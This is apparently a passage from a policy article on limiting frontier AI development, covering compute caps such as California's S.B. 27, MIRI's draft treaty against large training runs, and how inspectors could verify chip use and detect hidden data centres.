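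This share addresses recursive self-improvement more directly than a capability score does, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and a high share doesn't show how much faster the research goes. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems, and in the second quarter a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR later estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

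Computing power is easier to measure, and a rule could limit how much of it companies use to make models more capable. California's proposed S.B. 27 would let the state set such a limit. If a company uses 60% of its computing power for this research and the law allows 30%, it would have to halve the amount it uses. But if its total computing power doubled in the next year, that amount would return to its original level, so a limit on the share would have to fall over time or be replaced by a limit on the absolute amount. Companies could also classify borderline projects as safety work, so inspectors would need to review research plans as well as electricity use.

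### A treaty against the largest training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit led by Nate Soares, wants governments to stop the AI race. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the US and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise many smaller ones. People could keep using existing AI systems.

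The treaty's limit is low enough that it would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, and every model that California's law covers. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for training that starts from an existing model. This would restrict reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining loss does not cover.

Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 1,600 chips could reach the main limit of 10^24 operations in 18 days, while a cluster of 16 would need about five years.

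Better algorithms would gradually undermine this limit, as they do California's threshold. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the most troubling part of the draft, because inspectors can count chips but may find no trace of an idea outside a researcher's notebook, and because governments could misuse the power to decide which mathematics people may study.

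Amodei and the MIRI researchers disagree mainly about what safety research can achieve while companies keep building AI. Amodei thinks that careful developers can make AI safe if they have somewhat more time. MIRI's researchers think that nobody knows how to control superintelligence and that a modest delay would be far too short. If they are right, a treaty would need to last until researchers learned how to control it. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

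### What verification would need

Inspectors enforcing a treaty on training would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, and they would need a way to learn about anything they had missed. Counting new chips is the most practical part, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones and only a few companies make the memory they need. Chips already in use are harder to trace. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate of 140,000 would be enough for more than 80 clusters of 1,600 chips each.

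Once inspectors know where the chips are, they don't have to check all of them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model weights they are working on. The developer would then show how it had trained the model, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to see whether the records matched. If a company secretly used 2,000 of its 100,000 registered chips for a banned run, inspectors who checked 200 chips at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 2,000. The method does not help with unregistered chips, and it would require hardware or software that chips do not yet have as standard.

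Intelligence agencies could look for hidden data centres by checking satellite images and tracking purchases of electrical equipment. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, but 1,600 chips need only two or three megawatts, about as much as a large office complex. For a site that small, employees would be the best source, provided they could report it to an international body without being punished by their own government.

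| Requirement | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed limit | Compute thresholds that trigger duties in American states and the EU; proposals from Pachocki and Anthropic | A level at which every developer must stop |
| Chip counts | Manufacturers' sales records and US export licences | An international register that includes chips already in use |
| Data-centre inspection | METR's staff at Anthropic; the European Commission's power to examine models | Inspectors with access to data centres in both the US and China |
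| Reporting | Notices to the EU about large models, incident reports to American states, steps towards a US–China hotline | A common duty to report large training runs, including secret government ones |
| Consequences | Export controls, and the EU's power to keep a model off its market | An agreed response when a country breaks the limit |

Governments could build several of these parts before they agree on any limit. A chip register would help the US enforce its export controls, for example, and a common format for reporting large training runs would spare companies some duplicate paperwork. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement asks for this kind of preparation. But neither the US nor China has much reason to admit the other's inspectors to its most valuable data centres until both have agreed what the inspectors would enforce.
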